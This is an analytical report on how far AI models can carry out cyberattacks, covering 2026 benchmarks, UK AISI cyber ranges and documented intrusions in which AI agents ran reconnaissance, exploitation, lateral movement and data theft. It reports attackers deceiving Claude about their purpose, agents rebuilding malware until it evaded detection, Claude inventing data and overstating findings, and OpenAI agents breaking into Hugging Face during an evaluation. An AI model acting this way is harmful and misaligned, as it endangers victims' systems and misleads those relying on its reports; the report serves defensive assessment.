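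By September, Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI gave full credit if any of five attempts succeeded, so the result is not directly comparable with the July averages. The flaws were also public, and Astra had probably learned about some of them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw in V8 and used that instead.

In response, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public in the summer of 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days, so memory cannot explain all of its success.

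OpenAI's system card also compares the two models on tests that neither had saturated before Astra:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how finished programs function, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

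The security company Irregular ran FrontierCyber and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place). Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts reported more success with Astra. They gave it the source code of a widely used browser and watched without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

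The two sets of results concern different targets. OpenAI has withheld the product names because some systems may still be unpatched. Together, the results suggest that Astra can defeat some strong protections when given the source code and many hours to work, but not reliably.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model can improve at one without the other. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5 model had improved at finding flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that most measure exploit development. As of June 2026, the best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

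Epoch AI therefore looked at practical results. In May 2026, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

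### Evidence for each of the seven phases

Few tests measure reconnaissance separately. Most challenges name the target and describe what the attacker wants, which removes much of the phase. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 11% is one of the few separate scores, and it is out of date. The best evidence on researching people, rather than computers, comes from a phishing trial in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The trial used a tool that searched for information about each participant, and the information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

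Weaponization and exploitation are by far the best-tested phases, but the tests rarely separate them. A model that captures a flag in a test has usually both built an exploit and run it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and all four capability tests listed in its *System Card* (2026) concern finding or exploiting flaws. Weaponization also includes making the hidden program that the exploit installs, and there is much less evidence on that.

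Testing AI on delivery by phishing requires human subjects, because the result depends on whether people believe the email. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people among four kinds of phishing email. Of those who received generic emails, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote without help, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. In a trial with 112 participants a year earlier, between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed by hand.

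The 2024 trial had about 25 people per group on average, so it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The gap between personalised and generic messages, however, is too large to be explained by chance. The trial counted only clicks, so it does not show how many recipients would have given away a password or run a program. It also does not show how employees would react to a message that arrived during a normal working day.

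There is the least evidence about the installation and command-and-control phases. The most relevant scores are for evasion, which matters in both phases but is only part of what each involves. Irregular, which supplied the Google DeepMind challenges under its former name, Pattern Labs, also tested Astra on 22 single-skill challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws and 52% in evasion.

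This is the reverse of early 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at staying hidden and worst at exploitation. The challenges differed, so comparing the percentages does not measure how much evasion improved. But the reversal fits the explanation that the older model struggled mainly with long, exact commands, and that exploitation became easier once models could write those reliably, while hiding from security software remained difficult.

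A short challenge also cannot test whether the attacker still has access after the victim restarts the computer or after a month has passed, which is what makes installation valuable. For command and control, Rodriguez and colleagues included several techniques for disguising or relaying an attacker's traffic, but the success rate they report for operational security combines these with other skills. There are no comparable results on whether a model can keep directing compromised machines over weeks.

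For actions on objectives, the evidence covers individual steps. Astra's attack on the operating system shows that it can gain higher privileges on a machine where it already has an ordinary account. The DeepMind challenges tested ways of sending data out of a network. Which files are worth stealing and which machine to try next depend on what the attacker has already learned, so testers examine such decisions mainly on cyber ranges.

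### Conditions that the tests leave out

A capture-the-flag task normally has no one defending the system. A model can make hundreds of noisy attempts and still receive full marks if the last one works, whereas on a company's network the first few might alert the security team. Evasion challenges are more realistic because they include detection software, but they have no analyst who becomes suspicious, disconnects a machine and blocks the attack's source address.

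The tester also does the work that an attacker would have to do between phases. In ExploitGym, the model receives a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and the source code. A real attacker has to find out which software the victim runs, and a mistake there can make a working exploit useless.

Tests can also overstate how useful a model would be to attackers, who may only be able to obtain a version with safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. AISI warned that its results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can access, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference matters less for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the joint test.

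## Tests of AI on whole attack sequences

On a cyber range, or simulated network, the model has to connect the steps of an attack itself, for example by using a password from one machine to get into the next. In a single-skill test, the tester does this work. AISI built its ranges because even its expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps and take people hours, days or weeks.

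In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, one of the institute's researchers said that an agent on a range also has to backtrack when a route fails and recognise that a weakness found in one part of the network may exist in another.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The range AISI has used most in its published results, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, according to The Decoder. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software before it can take data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI groups the steps into nine milestones,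 ending with control of the whole network.

Cooling Tower, which has only seven steps, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or a power station. The route also passes through ordinary office computing, where the first model to make a serious attempt got stuck.

Both ranges begin after initial access, so "reconnaissance" in The Last Ones means looking around inside the network. The Unified Kill Chain calls this discovery, and the 2011 model counts it under its seventh phase, actions on objectives, along with most of the 32 steps. A successful run does not show that the model could have found out about Marta's conference talk or persuaded her to open the form. It also covers little of the weaponization and outside research that made up 55% of an average attack's cost in Google's survey.

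### From half the steps to complete attacks

Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the whole sequence, in three of ten runs. It did not finish Cooling Tower. Digital Watch reported soon afterwards that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete The Last Ones, in two of ten runs. AISI later gave the figure as three of ten.

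AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI noted that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions that share a name.

Ten runs are too few to measure such differences well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

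By the summer, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the range, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that both came close to completing it.

### How reliable each step has to be

If the steps are independent and a model succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, it finishes all 32 with probability *p*³². To finish 30% of runs, it needs *p* = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and to finish 60%, it needs about 98.4%. Reducing the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the number of completed attacks.

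These figures are also uncertain because there were so few runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate of about 7% to 65%, or a success rate of 92% to 98.7% per step.

AISI's results also show that the steps are not equally difficult. A model with a 98.4% chance of success at each step would finish the seven steps of Cooling Tower 89% of the time, but the newer Mythos Preview finished them 30% of the time. The designers of each range decide what counts as a step, and one step in Cooling Tower may demand as much as several in The Last Ones.

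The steps within a range also differ in difficulty. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. In an extreme case, a model that was certain to complete 31 of 32 steps and had a 30% chance at the other would finish as many runs as a model with a 96.3% chance at every step. The difference matters a great deal to a defender, because a single obstacle accounts for all of the first model's failures.

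Steps also depend on one another. Finding a map of the network early makes many later steps easier, and an agent that misreads its surroundings may carry the mistake through the rest of the run. A failed command rarely ends a run, since the agent can try again. If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding on each try and the tries are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding within three. But more tries add little if the agent does not know the necessary technique.

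The averages for the first Mythos Preview are consistent with this. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven runs reached about step 18 on average. If all steps were equally hard and independent, and the model could not retry, those seven runs would have ended around step 12. Seven runs cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that the model got through the early steps easily and that the hardest steps came later.

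When a model stalls, the reason is hard to determine even with a complete record of its steps. AISI notes that the model may lack the skill for one particular step or be unable to keep a long plan going. A short test of that skill could help tell which is the cause, which is one reason to keep using single tasks alongside ranges.

### What a larger computing budget buys

AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens in one run on The Last Ones, forty times the limit it set for single tasks when estimating time horizons. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens. A result such as "three of ten" therefore depends on the token limit as well as the model.

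Older models gained much less from extra tokens. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows GPT-4o levelling off early, while the newest models improve sharply after the first million tokens. The software around the model condenses the record of a long run so that the model can continue, but this helps only if the model can still tell where it is in the attack. GPT-4 could not keep track for long in the PentestGPT experiments, and with a larger token budget it would mostly have repeated itself more.

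At advertised prices, a full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. Anthropic indicated that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would put a full run at about $425. If three runs in ten succeeded, each completed attack would cost around $1,400, and if six in ten did, around $700. These are probably overestimates, because a successful run can stop before it uses all its tokens. Twenty hours of an expert's time, at the $500,000 salary in Google's survey, cost about $4,800.

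AISI did not penalise actions that would set off alarms on these ranges, so a model could use more tokens without risking detection. On a monitored network, a larger token budget could help less.

### How far downloadable models lag behind

In the summer of 2026, AISI compared two open-weight (downloadable) models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 had, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the strongest closed models even when it was released.

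The lag on single tasks was four to five months. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treated the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. It also said it had not tuned its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

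At a constant lag of seven months, a downloadable model would reach Mythos Preview's April level in November 2026. AISI warned against this kind of projection because the open models had been following the steady progress up to February and might not reproduce the sudden jump in April.

The open models are also cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help greatly if each had an independent chance of success, but not if they all stalled at the same step.

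### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately arranged weaknesses into a route through the network, so a model could finish the test by finding them. For a harder test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger protections and no deliberate route through it.

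Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run software that looks for attacks. The agent starts with no account in the network and has to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines. AISI gave the agent this goal and no further help.

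Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on The Last Ones in the summer, failed every time. Success on that weakly defended network was evidently a poor predictor of success on this test.

The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also much faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the systems, test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

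Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of a run like that. Nobody can calculate a success rate per step, because without a planned route there is no fixed number of steps.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the testers also made the task easier than they intended by misconfiguring a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services to manage accounts, unlike most organisations today. Other conditions may have held the models back, since AISI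 thought that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold is to devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. AISI tested both Astra models with their safeguards switched off and considered its findings consistent with the rating for both.

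Irregular also uses complete attack scenarios to test whether a model can plan, adapt and recover from failures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, a large improvement within one generation. GPT-6 Astra still failed about four times in ten, even though it solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

### When somebody is watching

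Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the length of the attack mattered less than it would in a real company. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each hour of detecting and removing the intruder. An agent that needs 42.6 hours would then escape detection about 1% of the time, one that needs 15.4 hours about 20%, and one that needs 5.3 hours about 57%. The 10% is invented, but the comparison shows that the faster model could have a much greater advantage on a monitored network than on this range, where both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

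Some evidence suggests that AI agents do attract defenders' attention. In another exercise, AISI used models to look for configuration errors in its own cloud systems. Its more advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. The exercise involved no attempt to steal anything or to stop the models, so it shows that defenders can see this kind of activity but not that they would respond in time.

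Few tests of complete sequences include the break-in. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, says in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that a leading model independently carried out the "full cyber kill chain" against a real network. Booz Allen's version of the chain begins with reconnaissance and initial access, which AISI's ranges leave out, and ends when the attacker controls the network's accounts. It has no separate stage for weaponization or command and control, so "full" does not mean all seven phases of the 2011 kill chain.

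### The judgement of the International AI Safety Report

These results made part of the International AI Safety Report's judgement out of date. The report said at the beginning of 2026 that AI could not reliably run long attack sequences without people. According to TechInformed, the judgement was based on agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of the operation's state and being unable to recover from simple errors without help.

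Mythos Preview showed in April that a model could complete a long sequence alone, but three or even six successes in ten are hard to call reliable. The claim that models could not do this reliably became much weaker in the summer, when two models came close to completing The Last Ones on average. It no longer held for a hardened but unmonitored network once GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded 12 times out of 12. An agent that works alone for 15 hours and reaches its goal every time must be able to track its position and recover from errors. Irregular's 59% result shows that this reliability does not yet extend to every kind of target.

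The report also stated that nobody had reported an attack that was fully autonomous from beginning to end. That statement can only be checked against records of real intrusions, because in the range tests people chose the target, provided a connection to the network and set the goal.

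## Intrusions in which AI carried out several phases

In the best-documented intrusions of 2025 and 2026, AI agents carried out several phases in a row, but a person usually chose the target and decided how far to go. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how attackers use its models, and from security companies that investigate break-ins.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

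The attackers wrote software that divided each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Anthropic describes the campaign in six stages, which only partly match the seven phases of the 2011 model.

| Stage | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave little guidance |
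| Finding and testing flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits and checked that they worked | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Collecting credentials and lateral movement | Found and tested passwords and moved between machines | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
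| Documentation | Wrote all the records | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit, get into the system and explore it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes making the final decision about what to take.

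AI therefore worked on most of the seven phases, but the case is weak evidence about weaponization, the most expensive phase in Google's survey. Although Claude wrote some exploits, the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available testing tools and developed little malware of its own.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not explain what protected the targets that the attackers failed to breach.

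Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over the following ten days. This kind of defence, in which the attacker's supplier withdraws a tool, does not fall under any of the seven phases and does not work against downloadable models.

### How much of GTG-1002 was autonomous

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" and people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort, but it did not define a unit of work. In the two timed examples, people account for somewhere between 1% and 14% of the working time, so the estimate must use a different measure or include work outside those examples. If work were counted in requests, the AI's share would be very high, since scanning a network takes thousands of requests and very few decisions.

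Anthropic also treats the speed of the requests, several per second at times, as proof that the AI worked autonomously. The speed shows that nobody was typing the requests by hand, but an ordinary scanner is just as fast, so speed alone cannot show that Claude chose the next step. According to Anthropic, the attackers' software kept track of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Some of the apparent autonomy may therefore have come from conventional software, as it did in the Incalmo experiments.

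The report names no victims and contains no logs, or indicators that other defenders could look for. Several outside security researchers objected at the time that nobody could check the account without logs or indicators. Anthropic did share information with the authorities and some of the affected organisations, and it published indicators for several cases it reported in 2026.

Anthropic had reasons both to understate the case and to exaggerate it. The misuse of its product was embarrassing, but in the report Anthropic also presented Claude as highly capable and argued that defenders need the same abilities. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results makes the account more credible.

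Other companies made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* claims that the campaign "marks the end of the necessity for the 'human-in-the-loop'". This contradicts Anthropic's account, in which people approved the most important moves. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and an analyst at its own research team, Unit 42, has described fully autonomous attacks as still emerging.

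### Four operations that Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI executed or orchestrated steps in most of the cyber operations described, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. The attackers in the cyber cases used only Anthropic's weaker models, not Mythos or Fable.

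The GTG-20006 operation extended from phishing to data theft. Anthropic links it to Russian espionage and considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. They took email from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

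AI compiled lists of people to target, set up the systems for sending phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. It also ran commands on victims' machines, collected passwords, moved through networks and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person made each targeting decision but otherwise mainly adjusted the instructions for the automated work. Anthropic mentions no major failure in this operation.

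The GTG-20006 case also weakens the argument that intruders must reuse their backdoors because new ones take too many resources to build. The group's agents tested its malicious programs against security products, then altered and rebuilt any that were detected until they went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, change their programs faster than defenders learn to recognise them. But the rebuilt programs belonged to one toolkit and served the same kinds of phishing campaign, so defenders could still look for patterns in the group's behaviour.

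AI's role in weaponization is clearest in GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. Their AI agents searched security products for unknown flaws, wrote exploits and tested them in the group's own laboratory, even while the operators were away. In one month, one automated process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Anthropic does not say how many of them were real, although the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product.

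GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It stole student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The operators mostly developed the system and read its results. They participated directly only in attacks on victims in China, although their agents also investigated foreign governments.

A single French-speaking activist ran GTG-50029, which targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. AI agents carried out reconnaissance before and after entry, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. Claude also helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. The activist then built a service that let visitors search by name for people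 linked to a political movement. The case supports Anthropic's claim that AI lets one person do work that used to require a team.

The Russian-speaking operator of GTG-50020 had stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies, then turned to the AI industry, mainly in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. The operator defined what to attack at each target, and AI agents looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. The agents attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The operator stole one AI vendor's access keys but tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model without success.

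Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. At least two involved newly discovered flaws, but attackers mostly used stolen credentials, phishing and known weaknesses. The change was in the amount of labour they needed. Anthropic also treats autonomy and harm as separate, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated.

### Evidence from victims' networks

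Unit 42 sees attacks from the victim's side and has to infer from the traces whether AI was involved. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) analyses campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents across several kinds of computer system. Dekel and Fakterman tracked more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). The targets included government, manufacturing, agriculture and education.

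The division of labour was similar in all of these intrusions. A person set the objective, provided initial access through a vulnerable web application and made strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to go after a payment system. The agent then did reconnaissance inside the network, collected passwords, gained higher privileges and moved to other machines. Few of the academic studies that Nie and colleagues reviewed had tested these later steps.

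Commands came much faster once the agent took over from a person, with the median gap between them falling from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds. In one attack, an agent ran roughly 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. The agents also left explanatory notes in their scripts. Together, the notes and the change of pace are better evidence of whether a person or an agent carried out each part than a high request rate alone.

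When a step failed, the agents often found another way. One agent tried five methods of gaining higher privileges, one after another. But each failed attempt gives a defender another chance to notice the intruder.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker got into a company's network and completed the intrusion in less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally need around two weeks to do the same work. The attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. AI agents mapped the network, collected credentials, took over administrative accounts and adjusted the plan as they went. They also wrote an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

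The case adds evidence about installation, which controlled tests have hardly covered. The agents helped set up several overlapping footholds, so removing one would not have removed the attacker. They failed to plant backdoors in one part of the company's systems because existing controls blocked the changes. Those controls worked despite the speed of the attack, but they stopped only one method of installation rather than the whole phase.

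During the ransom negotiations, the attacker claimed to have used AI, but someone demanding money has a reason to appear powerful. Unit 42 also found independent evidence of AI use, including requests to several AI models and files that passed information between agents.

IT Brew reports that in another case investigated by Unit 42, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with autonomous agents. An agent could look for more promising known flaws when its first attempts failed, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, or less than 1%. Such a campaign may still be profitable if each additional attempt costs almost nothing.

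Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that attackers used Cairn, an openly available agent framework, to break into organisations in those sectors.

### Three levels of AI involvement in attacks on Japan

In October 2026, researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, described three separate operations against organisations in Japan. They had examined servers that the attackers left exposed, which still held tools, target lists and command histories. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises their findings.

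The first operation used CyberStrikeAI, an openly available penetration testing tool, and divided the work among 44 agents. The system was set up to cover everything from reconnaissance and exploitation to command and control, data theft and reporting. In a short period it checked at least 19 organisations for exploitable weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. It produced a separate report on each organisation, all in the same format. These reports show that the system worked through its targets methodically, but not that it broke into all 19 or completed every phase against any of them.

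The second operation lasted 24 days in August and September. A person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. In one intrusion, the attacker stole land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email. The third operator was experienced and used AI only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI estimates that this operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October.

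The Hacker News' account describes a specific theft only in the second operation, where a person was in charge. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but they agree with Anthropic's observation that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. The comparison by Peng and colleagues showed that the number of agents is also a poor measure of ability. TrendAI's researchers thought that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although AI had given attackers more workers.

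### Why the published cases are not a fair sample

Each investigator sees only part of an attack. Anthropic can see what an attacker asks Claude to do, but not what the same attacker does with another company's model. An incident responder sees what happened in the victim's network, but may not know what instructions a person gave the agent. TrendAI could study the three operations because the attackers left their own servers unsecured. It could not have studied more careful attackers this way.

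Some kinds of attack are also more likely to be detected than others. Agents that issue a command every 1.4 seconds and leave notes about their reasoning are easy to identify as AI. If an attacker slowed the agents down and removed the notes, investigators might mistake their work for a person's. Attempts that fail at the first step may never be investigated. The reported success rates, from fewer than 1% of 460 targets to a third of 42, therefore cannot be combined into a general rate.

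Companies also decide which cases to publish, and nearly all of these companies sell AI models or protection against attacks. Similar reports from competitors make it unlikely that the whole trend is invented. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), for example, advises defenders on intrusions by agents that work at machine speed. But competitors can share an interest in making the threat look new.

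The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports on an investigation involving JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for responding to computer security incidents. It had found around 1,000 suspected servers since October, most of them hosting AI tools that search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. JPCERT/CC tracked between 600 and 700 of them. Its analyst Ken Sajo said such attacks were still at an early stage. The number of servers suggests that the activity is widespread, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or which decisions people rather than AI made.

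### The decisions people kept

People kept control over the choice of target more consistently than over any other part of the attack. That choice depends largely on the attacker's purpose, whether political, financial or military, which an agent cannot infer from a list of vulnerable machines. The division was less strict in GTG-10007. People set the original scope, but the results of each automated search added new targets to the next one, so AI helped decide how the scope expanded.

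In some cases, people also decided when to move to a riskier phase. GTG-1002's operators approved the start of exploitation and the use of stolen passwords. In the Unit 42 campaigns, people obtained initial access before the agents took over, and later redirected the agents towards particular systems. There is no sign that the technology required approval at exactly these points. The operators may have wanted to avoid exposure, or they may have distrusted the model's results because it had a record of inventing them.

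The last decision people commonly made was whether to keep the stolen data, sell it or demand a ransom. AI could sort the data by likely value, but people reviewed the results. Criminals make their money at this stage, so they have good reason to stay involved even if every earlier step is automated.

People who approved the AI's actions did not always control it closely. Anthropic found that members of one criminal network, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, often gave AI a general goal and let it work out the details. Many did not understand the systems they were attacking. A person who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work on an unfamiliar network can stop the attack but probably cannot judge each step.

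In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human attacker choosing the target.

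## Misuse counted across many accounts, by phase

Companies publish individual cases because they are unusual, so those cases cannot show what most attackers use AI for. A better way to find out is to sort the activity of hundreds of attackers by phase or by ATT&CK tactic and count how many used AI for each. These counts omit most of the detail about each attack, often including whether it worked.

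### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The most detailed count comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which three Anthropic researchers analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave them 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK.

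| Use of AI | Closest phase in the 2011 model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | Several phases | 84.4% |
| Developing malicious software and other capabilities | Weaponization | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | Actions on objectives | 55.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges and causing damage | Actions on objectives | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | 6.5% |

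Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), gives 67.3% as the main figure for preparing attacks, which is the share of accounts (560 of 832) that used AI to write malicious software. The 69% in the table also counts 14 accounts that developed other capabilities.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly in the early stages and much less once they are inside a network. The 55.9% for collecting data seems to contradict this, probably because of how the researchers counted. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecommunications company, used 11 months of the same data. It explains that a technique counted both when AI carried it out and when AI only wrote code for it. The label therefore describes the purpose of the work rather than the phase the attack had reached,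 so a program that copies files from victims' computers can count as data collection even if the attacker has not yet used it on anyone.

The low figure for lateral movement also has an explanation unrelated to AI. Attackers who never get into a network cannot move around in one. The study does not establish how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people who got into a network. If only 100 did, the 54 that used AI for lateral movement would be more than half of them.

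Anthropic may also detect some uses more easily than others. A request to write ransomware is hard to mistake for legitimate work, but system administrators routinely log in to one machine from another. If lateral movement is harder to detect for this reason, its true share is higher than 6.5%.

### The rise in risk scores

Anthropic also gave each account a score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how much the model could contribute, including whether the attacker used a tool that can act by itself. The last 30 reflect actual or possible consequences.

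Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice someone who has written working malware even when no victim is known. They acknowledge the drawback that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, a relative increase of about two-thirds. If the two periods contained similar numbers of accounts, chance cannot explain a difference this large.

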